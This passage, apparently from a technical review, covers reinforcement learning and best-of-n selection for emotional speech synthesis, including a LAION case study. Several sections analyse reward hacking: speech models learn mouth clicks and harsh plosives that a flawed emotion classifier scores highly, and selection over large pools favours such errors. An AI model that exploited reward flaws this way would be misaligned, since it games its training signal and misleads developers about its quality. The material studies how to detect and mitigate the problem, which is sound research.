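Gao and colleagues' DiffRO experiments needed no emotion-labelled recordings during reinforcement learning. The speech model received text and an instruction naming an emotion, and it learned how that emotion sounds from the reward model. The experiments kept a separate reward for intelligibility. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested emotion, and each figure is based on 50 clips.

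| Emotion | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 92% | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| Sad | 52% | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Angry | 76% | 84% | 80% | 92% |

All six figures rose, though a gain of 12 points is only six clips. The model also began to use laughter, sobs and audible breaths. The main doubt is about the classifier, which Gao and colleagues had also used to label the reward model's training data. If it mistakes loudness for anger, for example, the reward model probably learned the same mistake, and louder speech would be scored as a success. They report no listening test for emotion.

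Training can't do much for an attribute that a frozen part of the system determines. DiffRO failed to control recording quality because the later, frozen stages of CosyVoice 2 had learned from clean recordings and removed the noise. When the reward targeted a quality of 2 on a five-point scale, the reward model's estimate from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but another automatic measure of the finished audio's quality fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. Age and gender were also hard to control, since information about the speaker enters the system after the tokens are generated.

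### Levels of intensity

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EMORL-TTS*, tried to control both which emotion speech conveys and how strong it sounds. They first fine-tuned a speech model on emotional recordings labeled by intensity (weak, medium or strong). The labels came from a program that rates each recording for pleasantness, energy and dominance, and recordings further from the neutral point counted as more intense. They then trained the model with GRPO, using 16 takes per prompt and rewarding the correct emotion, the correct intensity and emphasis on chosen words.

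Listeners recognised the intended emotion in 76% of clips after fine-tuning and in 89% after GRPO. For intensity, they heard two clips and picked the stronger one, so guessing would give 50%. They correctly ordered weak and strong versions 80% to 85% of the time, depending on the emotion. Neighbouring levels were harder to tell apart, and for anger, listeners ordered weak and medium correctly only 56% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't run the intensity test on the model before GRPO, so fine-tuning alone may account for much of this result. Their published averages also don't match the averages calculated from their figures for each emotion, and they don't explain why.

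*Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained on ranked lists instead of a reward. A commercial speech generator produced 45,500 clips, in which ten voices read the same 350 sentences neutrally and in four emotions at three strengths. For the request "extremely sad", the list ranks the extremely sad clip first, then the moderately sad, slightly sad and neutral clips, and last a clip with a different emotion. Training compares every pair in the list, using the same log-probability ratios as DPO, and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart.

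Human judges compared Emo-LiPO with its base model and with two DPO versions.

| Opponent | Emo-LiPO's win rate for intensity control |
|---|---|
| CosyVoice, before this training | 86% |
| DPO on pairs with different emotions | 66% |
| DPO on pairs with different intensities of one emotion | 58% |

The last comparison suggests that most of the improvement comes from training on examples that differ in intensity, with full lists adding a modest amount. Full lists may help more with sound quality, where Emo-LiPO beat the intensity-trained DPO version 89% of the time. The comparison used only five judges, and its standard for "extremely sad" was whatever the commercial generator produced for that request.

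### Preferences at each denoising step

Some speech generators start from noise and refine it, as image generators do. A preference between two finished recordings gives such a model little information about which of its many steps went well. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization*, therefore introduced EASPO, which compares unfinished recordings. At a given step, the model makes four versions of the next state, and a reward model trained on noisy speech picks the best and the worst. The loss is

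(β × difference in log-probability ratios − difference in rewards)²

Training changes the model's probabilities in proportion to how much better one version is than another, while standard DPO uses only which one is better. Generation then continues from a randomly chosen version, which worked better than continuing from the better one.

Twenty listeners rated EASPO 4.28 out of 5 for emotional expression and 3.94 for naturalness, compared with 3.79 and 3.63 for the best of four other systems. These systems differ in much more than their training method. Shi and colleagues compare EASPO with the original model, before stepwise training, only on automatic measures, and the figures for the original model are identical to those for a different system, EmoDiff. It is therefore unclear how much the stepwise training improved the model.

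### Different emotions within one sentence

In *Post-Training Zero-Shot TTS for Fine-Grained Emotion and Duration Control*, Gao, Guo and Qin (2026) trained CosyVoice 2 to follow instructions about the emotion and duration of each segment of an utterance, so that a line of dialogue can, for example, begin calmly and end in anger. They fine-tuned the model to teach it what the instructions mean, and used GRPO to reward the resulting speech. Many recordings can satisfy the same instruction, so matching the tokens of one example is a poor test of success.

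They trained for emotion first, then duration, then both. One emotion classifier supplied the reward and a different one provided an independent check.

| After this stage | Correct emotion, reward classifier | Correct emotion, independent classifier | Duration within 15% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion fine-tuning | 55% | 43% | 25% |
| Emotion GRPO | 90% | 69% | 24% |
| Duration fine-tuning | 56% | 42% | 34% |
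| Duration GRPO | 53% | 40% | 52% |
| Joint GRPO | 77% | 56% | 55% |

Emotion GRPO raised the independent classifier's figure by 26 points, so most of the improvement was probably real. Duration fine-tuning then erased the improvement, even though the training data still included some emotion examples. Joint training restored about half of it.

Human raters listened to segments on which the two classifiers disagreed. When most raters agreed on an emotion, their choice matched the reward classifier's label 55% of the time and the independent classifier's 29% of the time. This is evidence against the model having merely learned to exploit the reward classifier's errors. The evidence is weaker for neutrally worded sentences, where the reward classifier detected the requested emotion in 71% of segments but the independent one detected it in only 41%. Emotional words may therefore have contributed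 to the results of the main test.

When the instruction specified both emotion and duration, the final model rarely satisfied all of it. It got every segment right, with acceptable intelligibility, in 9 of 170 utterances according to the reward classifier and in 3 according to the independent classifier. On separate tests, the model met all the emotion requests in 54% of utterances and all the exact durations in 32%. If the two kinds of success were unrelated, about 17% of utterances, or roughly 29 of the 170, would meet both.

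## When the reward rises and the output gets worse

Selection and training optimize only the reward, so they improve quality only as far as the reward tracks it. How much damage a poor reward does depends largely on whether the outputs it scores the very highest are actually good.

### When a poor reward only wastes samples

Suppose that reward and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, and that both are in standard deviations from their averages. Quality then splits into a part that the reward predicts and a part that it doesn't:

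quality = r × reward + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise is independent of the reward, so it averages zero among the winners too, and the winner's expected quality is therefore r times its expected reward. If the correlation r is 0.5, it takes nearly 600 samples to match the expected quality of the best of 10 under a perfect reward. If r is 0.1, picking the best of 1,000 gains only 0.32.

Under these assumptions, drawing more samples lowers the average quality of the selected take only if the correlation is negative. But with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 takes is still worse than a randomly drawn one about 17% of the time.

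### When the highest scores are errors

The normal model assumes that an extra point of reward means the same gain in quality at every reward level. This assumption often fails for learned rewards because outputs with very high scores are rare, and the reward model's training data may include few outputs like them.

In an invented example, 99% of a speech model's takes have a reward equal to their true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% contain a loud click. Listeners would rate their quality at −3, but the emotion classifier gives them a reward of 5, higher than almost any clean take receives.

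| n | Chance that the pool contains a click | Winner's average reward | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.81 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 5.00 | −3.00 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at about 11 samples, and by 60 the winner is worse on average than a random take. Yet across random takes, this reward correlates with quality at 0.73, well above the 0.50 of LAION's burst scorer. A developer who checked the reward on 50 random takes would have a 61% chance of finding no clicks.

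### How the damage grows with n

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early study of this effect in 2022. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that when the true reward guided selection or training, quality rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. By that rule, going from 10 samples to 1,000 about doubles the gain, which agrees with the normal model. When a learned reward was used instead, moving further from the base model could make the outputs worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples.

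*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a mathematical account. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it proves that best-of-n falls short of an ideal way of responding by at most

C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

C measures coverage. If the ideal is to draw only from outputs that make up 5% of the base model's samples, C is 20. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs.

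The second term contains √n because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. If the large errors are all among the top-scoring outputs, selection can multiply the mean squared error by n, and so the typical error by √n. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.16 at n = 10 and 0.5 at n = 100. The paper constructs cases in which the loss actually grows at about this rate.

The best n balances the two terms, but it differs between prompts and developers rarely know it. Even at the best n, a more accurate reward improves the guarantee slowly. Reducing the reward's error ε to an eighth reduces the shortfall only to about a quarter, while the best possible method would reduce it to an eighth.

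The paper proposes a method that achieves this faster rate. It multiplies each output's base probability by

max(0, (reward − c) / b)

where b sets the strength and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with rewards below c drop out, and the weight of the others grows in a straight line with the reward. Since the reward has a maximum, so does the weight, and no output can become more than a fixed number of times as likely, whatever n is. If that number is 5, clicks that occur in 1% of the base model's takes can occur in at most 5% of the final ones.

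The program estimates c from a pool of samples, then goes through candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The table compares this method with ordinary best-of-n on school mathematics problems. Each figure is the change in accuracy relative to one random answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Capped weighting |
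|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With the two strongest, ordinary best-of-n still did no harm at this size, and the new method brought no benefit. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the figures use its best strength setting in each case but a fixed n for best-of-n. Many of the differences across the paper's tests were not statistically significant.

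### Softer selection

Aminian and colleagues analyse soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random, weighting each by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. They convert rewards to percentiles, so that a reward of 0.9 means an output beats 90% of the base model's samples, and then derive upper bounds on the loss. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any output. For the soft version, it depends on a smaller quantity, an average that gives large errors extra weight. But the soft version's bound also has an extra term proportional to λ, because the method does not always pick the best output.

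Softening can therefore help when the reward has large errors, but it hurts when the reward is accurate. It also limits how far the output distribution can shift. At λ = 0.5, no output becomes more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely, and the KL divergence stays below 2 nats for any n.

In the experiment, a language model with one billion parameters generated up to 256 answers to each prompt. The prompts were designed to provoke harmful replies, and another language model scored how harmless the selected answers were. With a strong reward model, scores rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8. With a weak one, scores for ordinary best-of-n fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. But all the scores with the weak model lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of selection rule.

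### More samples, more false approvals

A rising average can hide failures on particular prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge and accepted any continuation it scored as more positive than negative. The reward model learned from 10,000 simulated choices, each between two continuations with the option of rejecting both, so a reward above zero meant the model predicted that the text was acceptable.

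As n grew from 1 to 32, the winners' average true score rose, but the reward model also approved more winners that were unacceptable. These false acceptances rose from 104 to 210 because of hard prompts, for which the language model almost never writes anything acceptable. Suppose that every continuation of such a prompt is bad and that the reward model wrongly approves 5% of them. The chance of a false acceptance is then 5% with one sample and 81% with 32.

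The paper presents the experiment as evidence about hard prompts, but its count covers all test prompts. Part of the increase also comes from the reward model approving more winners of every kind as n grows, so the count doesn't measure how much less reliable the reward model's approvals became.

The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold as samples accumulate. If a threshold of zero rejects a single bad sample 95% of the time, the threshold for 32 samples must reject all 32 bad samples 95% of the time, which means that only about one bad sample in 600 can pass it. The program drew 16 samples and stopped if the best one passed the threshold for 16. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and applied the higher threshold for 32.

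False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, but the share of acceptable winners that the program approved also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%. (The published counts add up to 2,000, although the text describes 1,000 prompts.) The method suits a customer-service system that can pass a difficult request to a person. It is less useful for an audiobook, where every line needs a take.

### Clicks that passed for emotion

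Clicks like those in the invented example have also occurred in a real speech model. DiffRO trains a speech model by passing the reward model's gradient back into it. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way to express emotion began to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". The emotion classifier that supplied the reward gave these noises high scores, while pronunciation and naturalness got worse.

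DiffRO is especially prone to this because the gradient can lead straight to an error in the classifier, whereas a method such as GRPO has to produce a click by chance before it can reinforce one.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, RRPO, keeps DiffRO's training procedure and changes the reward model. They used CosyVoice 2 and 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Twenty native speakers rated 50 new sentences from each of four systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

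| System | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| With DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| With RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO's speech sounded considerably more emotional than the original model's, so the training partly achieved its aim despite the clicks. Wang and colleagues describe it as substantially less natural than the fine-tuned model's speech. The naturalness ratings differ by 0.11 and their intervals overlap, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of harm, and the audible clicks are better evidence.

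RRPO has the highest average on both scales, but its intervals overlap with DiffRO's on both and with the fine-tuned model's on naturalness. A difference can still be real when the intervals overlap. If we treat the ratings as independent, RRPO leads DiffRO by about 2.5 standard errors in naturalness, which is fairly convincing, and by about 1.9 in emotional expression, which is borderline.

RRPO makes three changes to the way the reward model learns:

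- **Label smoothing** replaces certainty with a slightly spread-out target. For a sad recording, the target is 92% sad and 2% for each of the other four emotions. The classifier then has less reason to give extreme scores.
- **Energy-adaptive mixup** overlays part of one recording on another and trains the classifier on both labels, weighted by the length and loudness of the added part. A brief sound should therefore shift the score a little instead of flipping it.
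- **Adversarial training** calculates which small change to the classifier's internal representation of a recording would increase its error the most. The classifier then learns to give the right label despite that change.

Wang and colleagues tested how accurately the new reward model recognised emotions in three other collections of recordings. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on one Chinese collection, from 50.9% to 54.8% on another, and from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English one. Mixup brought the largest gain. Adversarial training raised accuracy on one collection and slightly reduced it on the other two.

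Better recognition of real speech makes a classifier harder to exploit only if the weaknesses that cause its errors on real speech also make it exploitable. That is plausible, but counting the clicks before and after would have tested it directly. It is also unclear whether the original reward model was trained on the same 10,000 labelled recordings. If it wasn't, some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

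### Words and emotion in the same tokens

Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *HPRO*, trace the problem to the speech tokens. Each token carries information about both the words and how they are spoken. Training that changes tokens to make speech sound angrier can therefore damage the words, even if the emotion classifier works well. They argue that a more robust classifier, as in RRPO, doesn't remove this conflict.

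The reward model first splits the speech tokens into two streams. A speech-recognition task trains the content stream to hold the words, while emotion labels train the style stream. The content stream has 1,296 possible values per token and the style stream only 64, so neither can carry much else. Rewards then apply at three levels: short frames of sound, single words and whole sentences. Training starts with the frames and adds the other levels in turn, so that the model has a stable basis before it optimises for overall emotion.

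Nie and colleagues removed rewards one group at a time. Emotion similarity compares the generated speech with a real recording, and higher is better.

| Rewards | Word error rate | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 5.42% | 0.641 |
| All | 4.02% | 0.672 |
| All except content | 13.61% | 0.584 |
| All except emotion | 3.80% | 0.637 |
| Only speech recognition and sentence-level emotion | 4.35% | 0.662 |

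Without content rewards, the speech recogniser got more than three times as many words wrong as with the full set of rewards. Emotion similarity also fell well below its starting point. Nie and colleagues see a trade-off between words and emotion, but a trade-off should have raised emotion similarity. Garbled speech probably stops sounding like any clear emotion. The result shows that emotion rewards need to be combined with something that keeps the words recognisable, and that without it even the emotion can get worse.

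The evidence for splitting the tokens is weaker. The last row, Nie and colleagues' own simulation of DiffRO, comes close to the full system on both measures. But it still uses the split tokens and a reward for correct words, so it doesn't test unsplit tokens with the same content reward. Staged training may also affect the comparison. The reduced versions used all their rewards from the start, whereas the full system's figures are identical to those from its staged training.

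In the listening test, 18 people gave HPRO average scores of 4.17 for naturalness and 3.65 for how well the emotion suited the words, compared with 4.09 and 3.53 for CosyVoice 2. IndexTTS2 scored slightly higher on emotion, at 3.69. Individual ratings varied by about 0.2 to 0.4 around these averages, so the ranking is uncertain. HPRO's clearest advantage is therefore in intelligibility.

### Larger reward models for images

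For images, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists different signs of reward hacking: oversaturated colours, artificial textures, fine grid patterns, asymmetrical faces and a loss of variety. One cause it describes also applies to speech and text. The generator keeps changing during training while the reward model stays fixed, so over time the generator can learn the patterns that the reward model overrates.

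In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by making the reward model larger. Their reward model is given two images for the same prompt and asked whether the second is better, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". During training, the comparison image is one of the best from a pool of up to 16. They trained the image generator Seedream 3.0 with reward models of five sizes, and people then checked whether the images showed the main elements of 240 prompts.

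| Reward model's parameters | Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data | Score for matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 |

Because people scored the results, the gains don't simply reflect errors in the reward model. The reward model's size mattered more than the question format. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored each image separately, already reached 80.7. Size helped less on another generator, FLUX.1-dev, where the smallest reward model raised the score from 67.0 to 70.7 and the largest raised it to 73.6.

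Wu and colleagues go further and say they have resolved reward hacking. They base this on reward variance, which stayed high late in training with large reward models but shrank with small ones. They take low variance to mean that the generator has settled on a narrow set of high-scoring images. This evidence is indirect, since high variance shows only that images still receive different scores. The images could all share one glossy style, and people checking for the elements of a prompt might not object. A year later, *PAST* (2026) still described the problem in image models as unresolved.

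### Choosing a remedy

The click example allows a rough comparison of the remedies, because in it we know the true quality of every take.

| Approach | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Best of 100, no remedy | −0.98 |
| Best of 11 | 1.11 |
| Weights of e^(r/λ) on the raw reward, at the best λ | 0.18 |
| Weights of e^(r/λ) on percentiles, λ = 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Best of 100, with half of the clicks scored correctly | 0.34 |
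| Best of 100, with all clicks scored correctly | 2.50 |

Reducing n is the easiest remedy and works well here, but only if someone knows the value of n at which quality peaks. To find it, people have to rate the selected outputs at several values of n, because the reward keeps rising even after quality starts to fall.

The third row describes both soft selection from a very large pool and ideal training with a KL penalty, which have the same target distribution. Both do badly because the exponential turns the clicks' reward of 5 into an enormous weight. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't matter how far the clicks are ahead. Converting rewards to percentiles gives soft selection the same protection. Its result is then about as good as best-of-n with the best choice of n, and stays that good however large the pool becomes.

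A KL penalty works best against outputs that the base model almost never produces, such as the strings of repeated words that Ziegler and colleagues saw when they trained without one. It is much weaker against a flaw that is already fairly common. If 1% of the base model's takes contain a click, a model can put a click in every take while moving only log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base model, which is less than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

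Ichihara and colleagues study penalties that apply during selection. One version penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Another subtracts each candidate's average distance from the other candidates, measured by numerical representations of their meaning, and a third uses the length of the text. To explain why such penalties help, they imagine an opponent who can lower the rewards within limits. Choosing with a KL penalty is the same as choosing the best option in the worst case this opponent can create. The opponent can lower the reward of an output with base probability p by at most β × log(1/p), so the method allows for larger errors on rarer outputs. This guarantee covers a version that picks the winner at random, and the simpler version that always picks the top candidate only approximates it.

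For speech, penalizing each take for its distance from the others should reduce clicks if most takes are clean. But an unusually moving performance is also unlike the others, so the penalty could remove what the user was looking for.

Correcting the reward model has the largest potential benefit, because it makes large pools useful again. A partial correction helps much less. If half of the clicks are still overrated, the best of 100 has an average quality of only 0.34, so a developer would still need to reduce n. A separate reward for content can work as well as a better emotion classifier if it detects the flaw. A speech recogniser will detect garbled words, as in HPRO, but it may transcribe a sentence perfectly despite a click. Detecting clicks requires a measure of sound quality or naturalness.

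When a developer has a few hundred examples with trustworthy scores, a program can also learn how much to rely on the reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about images, using artificial rewards that were right from 0% to 100% of the time. The program used 200 questions with known answers to learn one weight for the reward and another for the language model's own probabilities. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the program reduced the reward's weight to zero. If negative weights were allowed, it instead used the bad reward as a guide to which answers were wrong.

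This works for a reward that is unreliable throughout, but it may miss a reward that is usually right and fails only on the highest-scoring outputs. In the click example, 200 random takes would contain about two clicks, and 13% of the time they would contain none. Listeners would find the problem much sooner by rating the winners from large pools, since 63% of the winners from pools of 100 would contain a click.

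## A speech model that learned timing but not emotional intensity

In August 2026, LAION tried to train its 4.55-billion-parameter voice-acting model to perform emotions at a requested strength, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and GRPO in turn. The same project taught the model precise timing, but the emotion score barely moved, whereas reward hacking would have raised it. Schuhmann documents the attempts in enough detail to narrow down what went wrong.

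### The request and the scores

Users of this model version write a timed script, which gives the length in seconds of every sentence, pause and vocal burst. A script might contain a 3.4-second sentence, a 0.6-second pause and a 0.3-second sigh. A stage direction such as "intensely amused" goes before the sentence, and its adverb specifies the strength of the emotion. LAION's *40 emotion adapters for MOSS voice-acting v2 SFT-3* lists four levels of strength, based on how a recording's emotion score ranks among the 3.1 million recordings in LAION's corpus. The last column shows how often each level occurred in a sample of the fine-tuning data.

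| Level | Percentile | Typical adverbs | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.40–0.70 | barely, faintly | 8% |
| Moderate | 0.70–0.90 | clearly, noticeably | 10% |
| Intense | 0.90–0.98 | strongly, intensely | 23% |
| Extreme | 0.98–1.00 | overwhelmingly, extremely | 59% |

LAION tested each model on 80 prompts with four takes per prompt, usually asking for the intense level. The percentiles below use a corrected scale on which zero means no measurable emotion.

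A program can measure a clip's length directly, but the scores for emotion, naturalness, bursts and intelligibility all come from learned models. *The Voice-Acting Actor* (Schuhmann, 2026), a later report on the project, says that LAION had published 2,000 pairs of clips for a listening test by 9 September but had not yet collected any votes.

### How the model learned timing

LAION fine-tuned the model on about 398,000 recordings, using scripts whose numbers came from the recordings. The run took 29 minutes on 128 GPUs. Afterwards, the median error in a clip's total length was 0.10 seconds, slightly more than one of the 0.08-second frames in which the model generates sound, and 99.4% of clips were within half a second of the requested length.

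Timing is well suited to supervised training. About 70% of the examples contained exact durations, which varied widely, and the model also received the total number of frames to produce.

However, the model doesn't fully control pace. Schuhmann found that it rarely speaks more slowly than about 18 characters per second. If the script allows more time than the words need, the model fills the rest with silence. LAION tried to fix this with about 122,000 examples that also stated the speaking rate, but the new number had no effect. The rate was calculated from the text and the duration, which were already in the prompt, so it didn't help the model predict the recording.

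The first scripts also left out the stage directions by accident. When LAION put directions back into the prompts without retraining the model, the speech recogniser got about half the words wrong, compared with 11% without directions. In one clip, the model only repeated "ah". Another half-hour of fine-tuning, with directions in the scripts, reduced the word error rate to 10% and the median timing error to 0.08 seconds.

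That restored the format but not control over intensity. When prompts specified a percentile between 0.90 and 0.98, the clips averaged 0.349, and only 14 of 320 fell in that range.

### Four sets of preference pairs

LAION next trained adapters with DPO, using four sets of paired recordings. The first set had about 236,000 pairs. In half of them, the preferred recording was the more intense of two in the same voice. In the rest, the preferred recording had the right length, and the other stopped early or ran too long. The second set had almost eight times as many pairs, including nine times as many about emotion.

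In all these emotion pairs, the more intense recording won, so a model could rank them correctly by always favouring intense speech and ignoring the instruction. To remove this shortcut, LAION added about 474,000 flipped pairs. A program took two recordings of similar length from one voice, one from the top 1% of that voice's recordings for an emotion or vocal quality and one from the bottom 1%. Each pair appeared twice, once with an instruction for a high level, where the top recording won, and once with an instruction for a low level, where the bottom one won. The program also replaced the spoken words in the prompt with dots so that a model couldn't use them to work out the answer.

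A model that ignored the instruction would get 50% of the flipped pairs right. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 56% early in training to 98% at the end, so the model had learned to use the instruction when comparing recordings, but the speech it generated was no more intense than before.

The fourth set added pairs in which both recordings were intense but expressed different emotions, and the instruction named one of them. The model therefore could not use general expressiveness as a shortcut on these pairs. The table shows the best checkpoint from each set.

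| Training | Emotion percentile | Requested bursts present | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.349 | 67% | 9.9% |
| First set of pairs | 0.352 | 69% | 11.2% |
| Eight times as many pairs | 0.340 | 71% | 10.9% |
| With flipped pairs | 0.337 | 77% | 9.5% |
| With pairs of intense recordings | 0.354 | 76% | 9.8% |

The ten-point rise in bursts is probably real, but the emotion figures look like noise. Schuhmann describes the model in the last row as the only preference-trained one to beat the supervised model on emotion, but the first set had already beaten it with 0.352. Neither lead means much, because when LAION tested a single emotion adapter at seven strengths, the average varied between 0.332 and 0.357 with no clear pattern.

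The runs on the three larger sets hit a six-hour limit before finishing one pass through their data. More training might have helped, but the best result was only 0.005 above the supervised model and about 0.55 below the bottom of the requested range.

### Why GRPO had little to learn from

Because GRPO scores the model's own takes instead of fixed recordings, it could in principle reward the model directly for speaking more intensely. LAION's reward weighted emotion and quality at 40% each and bursts at 20%. The emotion part was high only if a take came close to the requested level.

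In an invented example of the difficulty, a speech model produces four clearly spoken takes for a request for extreme anger, which requires a percentile of at least 0.98. All four fall far short, so LAION's original formula gives them all zero for emotion.

| Take | Anger percentile | Emotion reward | Quality | Bursts | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
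| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.52 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.44 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.28 | −1.34 |

Take D is the angriest, but training makes it less likely because it has lower quality and lacks the burst. Take B is the least angry and gets the strongest reinforcement. Giving emotion more weight wouldn't help, because even a weight of 0.8 would be multiplied by zero.

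In the best-known form of this problem, every take in a group has the same total reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage collapse" and points out that ordinary training curves don't show it. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight samples per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards in 59% of 16,882 training steps, and the share rose during training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO therefore learns mostly from tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

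LAION's version was harder to spot because the total rewards still varied within groups, with an average standard deviation of 0.106. The model could still learn about bursts and intelligibility while learning almost nothing about extreme emotion.

The results by requested level partly support this account. The table shows the average emotion reward in the first and last thirds of the fourth GRPO run.

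| Requested level | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Intense | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Extreme | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Rewards for extreme requests were very low, as expected if nearly every take missed. They doubled during the run, but each average covers only about 13 groups, so the increase could be chance. Intense requests averaged 0.23, so some takes earned a reward, and the explanation fits those prompts less well.

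The runs were also short. The fourth run processed 176 groups of 16, or 2,816 takes. In Zhang and Liu's work on positioning objects, even 26,000 training images barely helped. We can learn even less from LAION's three earlier runs, because one crashed and the other two had faulty prompts.

In the fifth run, LAION changed the emotion reward so that it rises steadily from zero until the emotion reaches the requested level. In the invented group, the four emotion rewards become 0.20, 0.10, 0.36 and 0.51. Take C then has the highest advantage, at +1.15, and take D's penalty shrinks from −1.34 to −0.58. LAION also started with easier requests and stopped penalising word error rates below 15%.

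The emotion reward during training was much higher than in the fourth run, mainly because the new formula and the easier requests made high scores easier to get. On the standard test, the emotion percentile was 0.328, compared with 0.347 after the fourth run and 0.349 without GRPO. Schuhmann suspects that rewarding partial progress removed the incentive to reach the requested level. This explanation is uncertain because the ramp still gives the highest reward for reaching that level, and a gap of about 0.02 could be noise.

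### Adapters trained on intense speech

The clearest gains came from 40 specialist adapters, one for each emotion. LAION trained each on the top 1% of recordings for its emotion, leaving out those that scored below the corpus median for genuineness or burst naturalness. Without that filter, the adapters might have learned to overact, because the most intense recordings in the corpus tended to sound less genuine.

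A strength of 2 doubles an adapter's added weights. LAION tested the 31 adapters ready at the time, with eight prompts each. Every prompt specified the adapter's own emotion at the extreme level, along with a vocal burst. LAION kept each adapter's prompts and random seed the same at every strength.

| Strength | Emotion percentile | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.430 | 14.6% |
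| 1 (as trained) | 0.441 | 13.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.471 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.492 | 18.4% |

The emotion percentile was 0.084 higher with the adapter at double strength than without it (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.123), and 0.064 higher at a strength of 1.5 (0.030 to 0.098). Scores for helplessness, bitterness and contempt fell at double strength, but each of those results is based on only eight clips.

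At double strength, five of 248 clips also failed badly, with at least as many errors in the speech recogniser's transcript as words in the script. Two of these clips turned into repeated "ha ha ha", with about eleven errors for every word in the script. Without those two, the average error rate would have been 9.5%. LAION therefore recommends a strength of 1.5, and double strength only when a program generates several takes and can discard the failures.

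A larger study casts doubt on the benefit of exceeding the trained strength. Schuhmann reports that across all 40 emotion adapters, the emotion score rose by 0.035 at the trained strength, then changed by only −0.003 between strengths 1 and 1.5. The smaller study found a similar gain of 0.033 at the trained strength, but the further rise it found above that strength may depend on its prompts, which all asked for extreme emotion and a burst.

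A general adapter, trained on intense recordings of all the emotions together, showed no consistent gain at any strength. Schuhmann suggests this is because a general adapter averages many directions, while a specialist has only one to amplify. But the specialists also tended to make speech sound more emotional even when the request was neutral.

Earlier adapters had larger effects on an older version of the model. LAION's *MOSS Mediathek emotion LoRAs* describes nine adapters trained on emotional speech from German public broadcasting. They raised the average score for the requested emotion by 48% to 71%, based on 40 takes per adapter, but genuineness fell from 3.18 to between 2.60 and 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6. On a combined score that included both measures, none differed detectably from the base model.

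### Other ways to push the model

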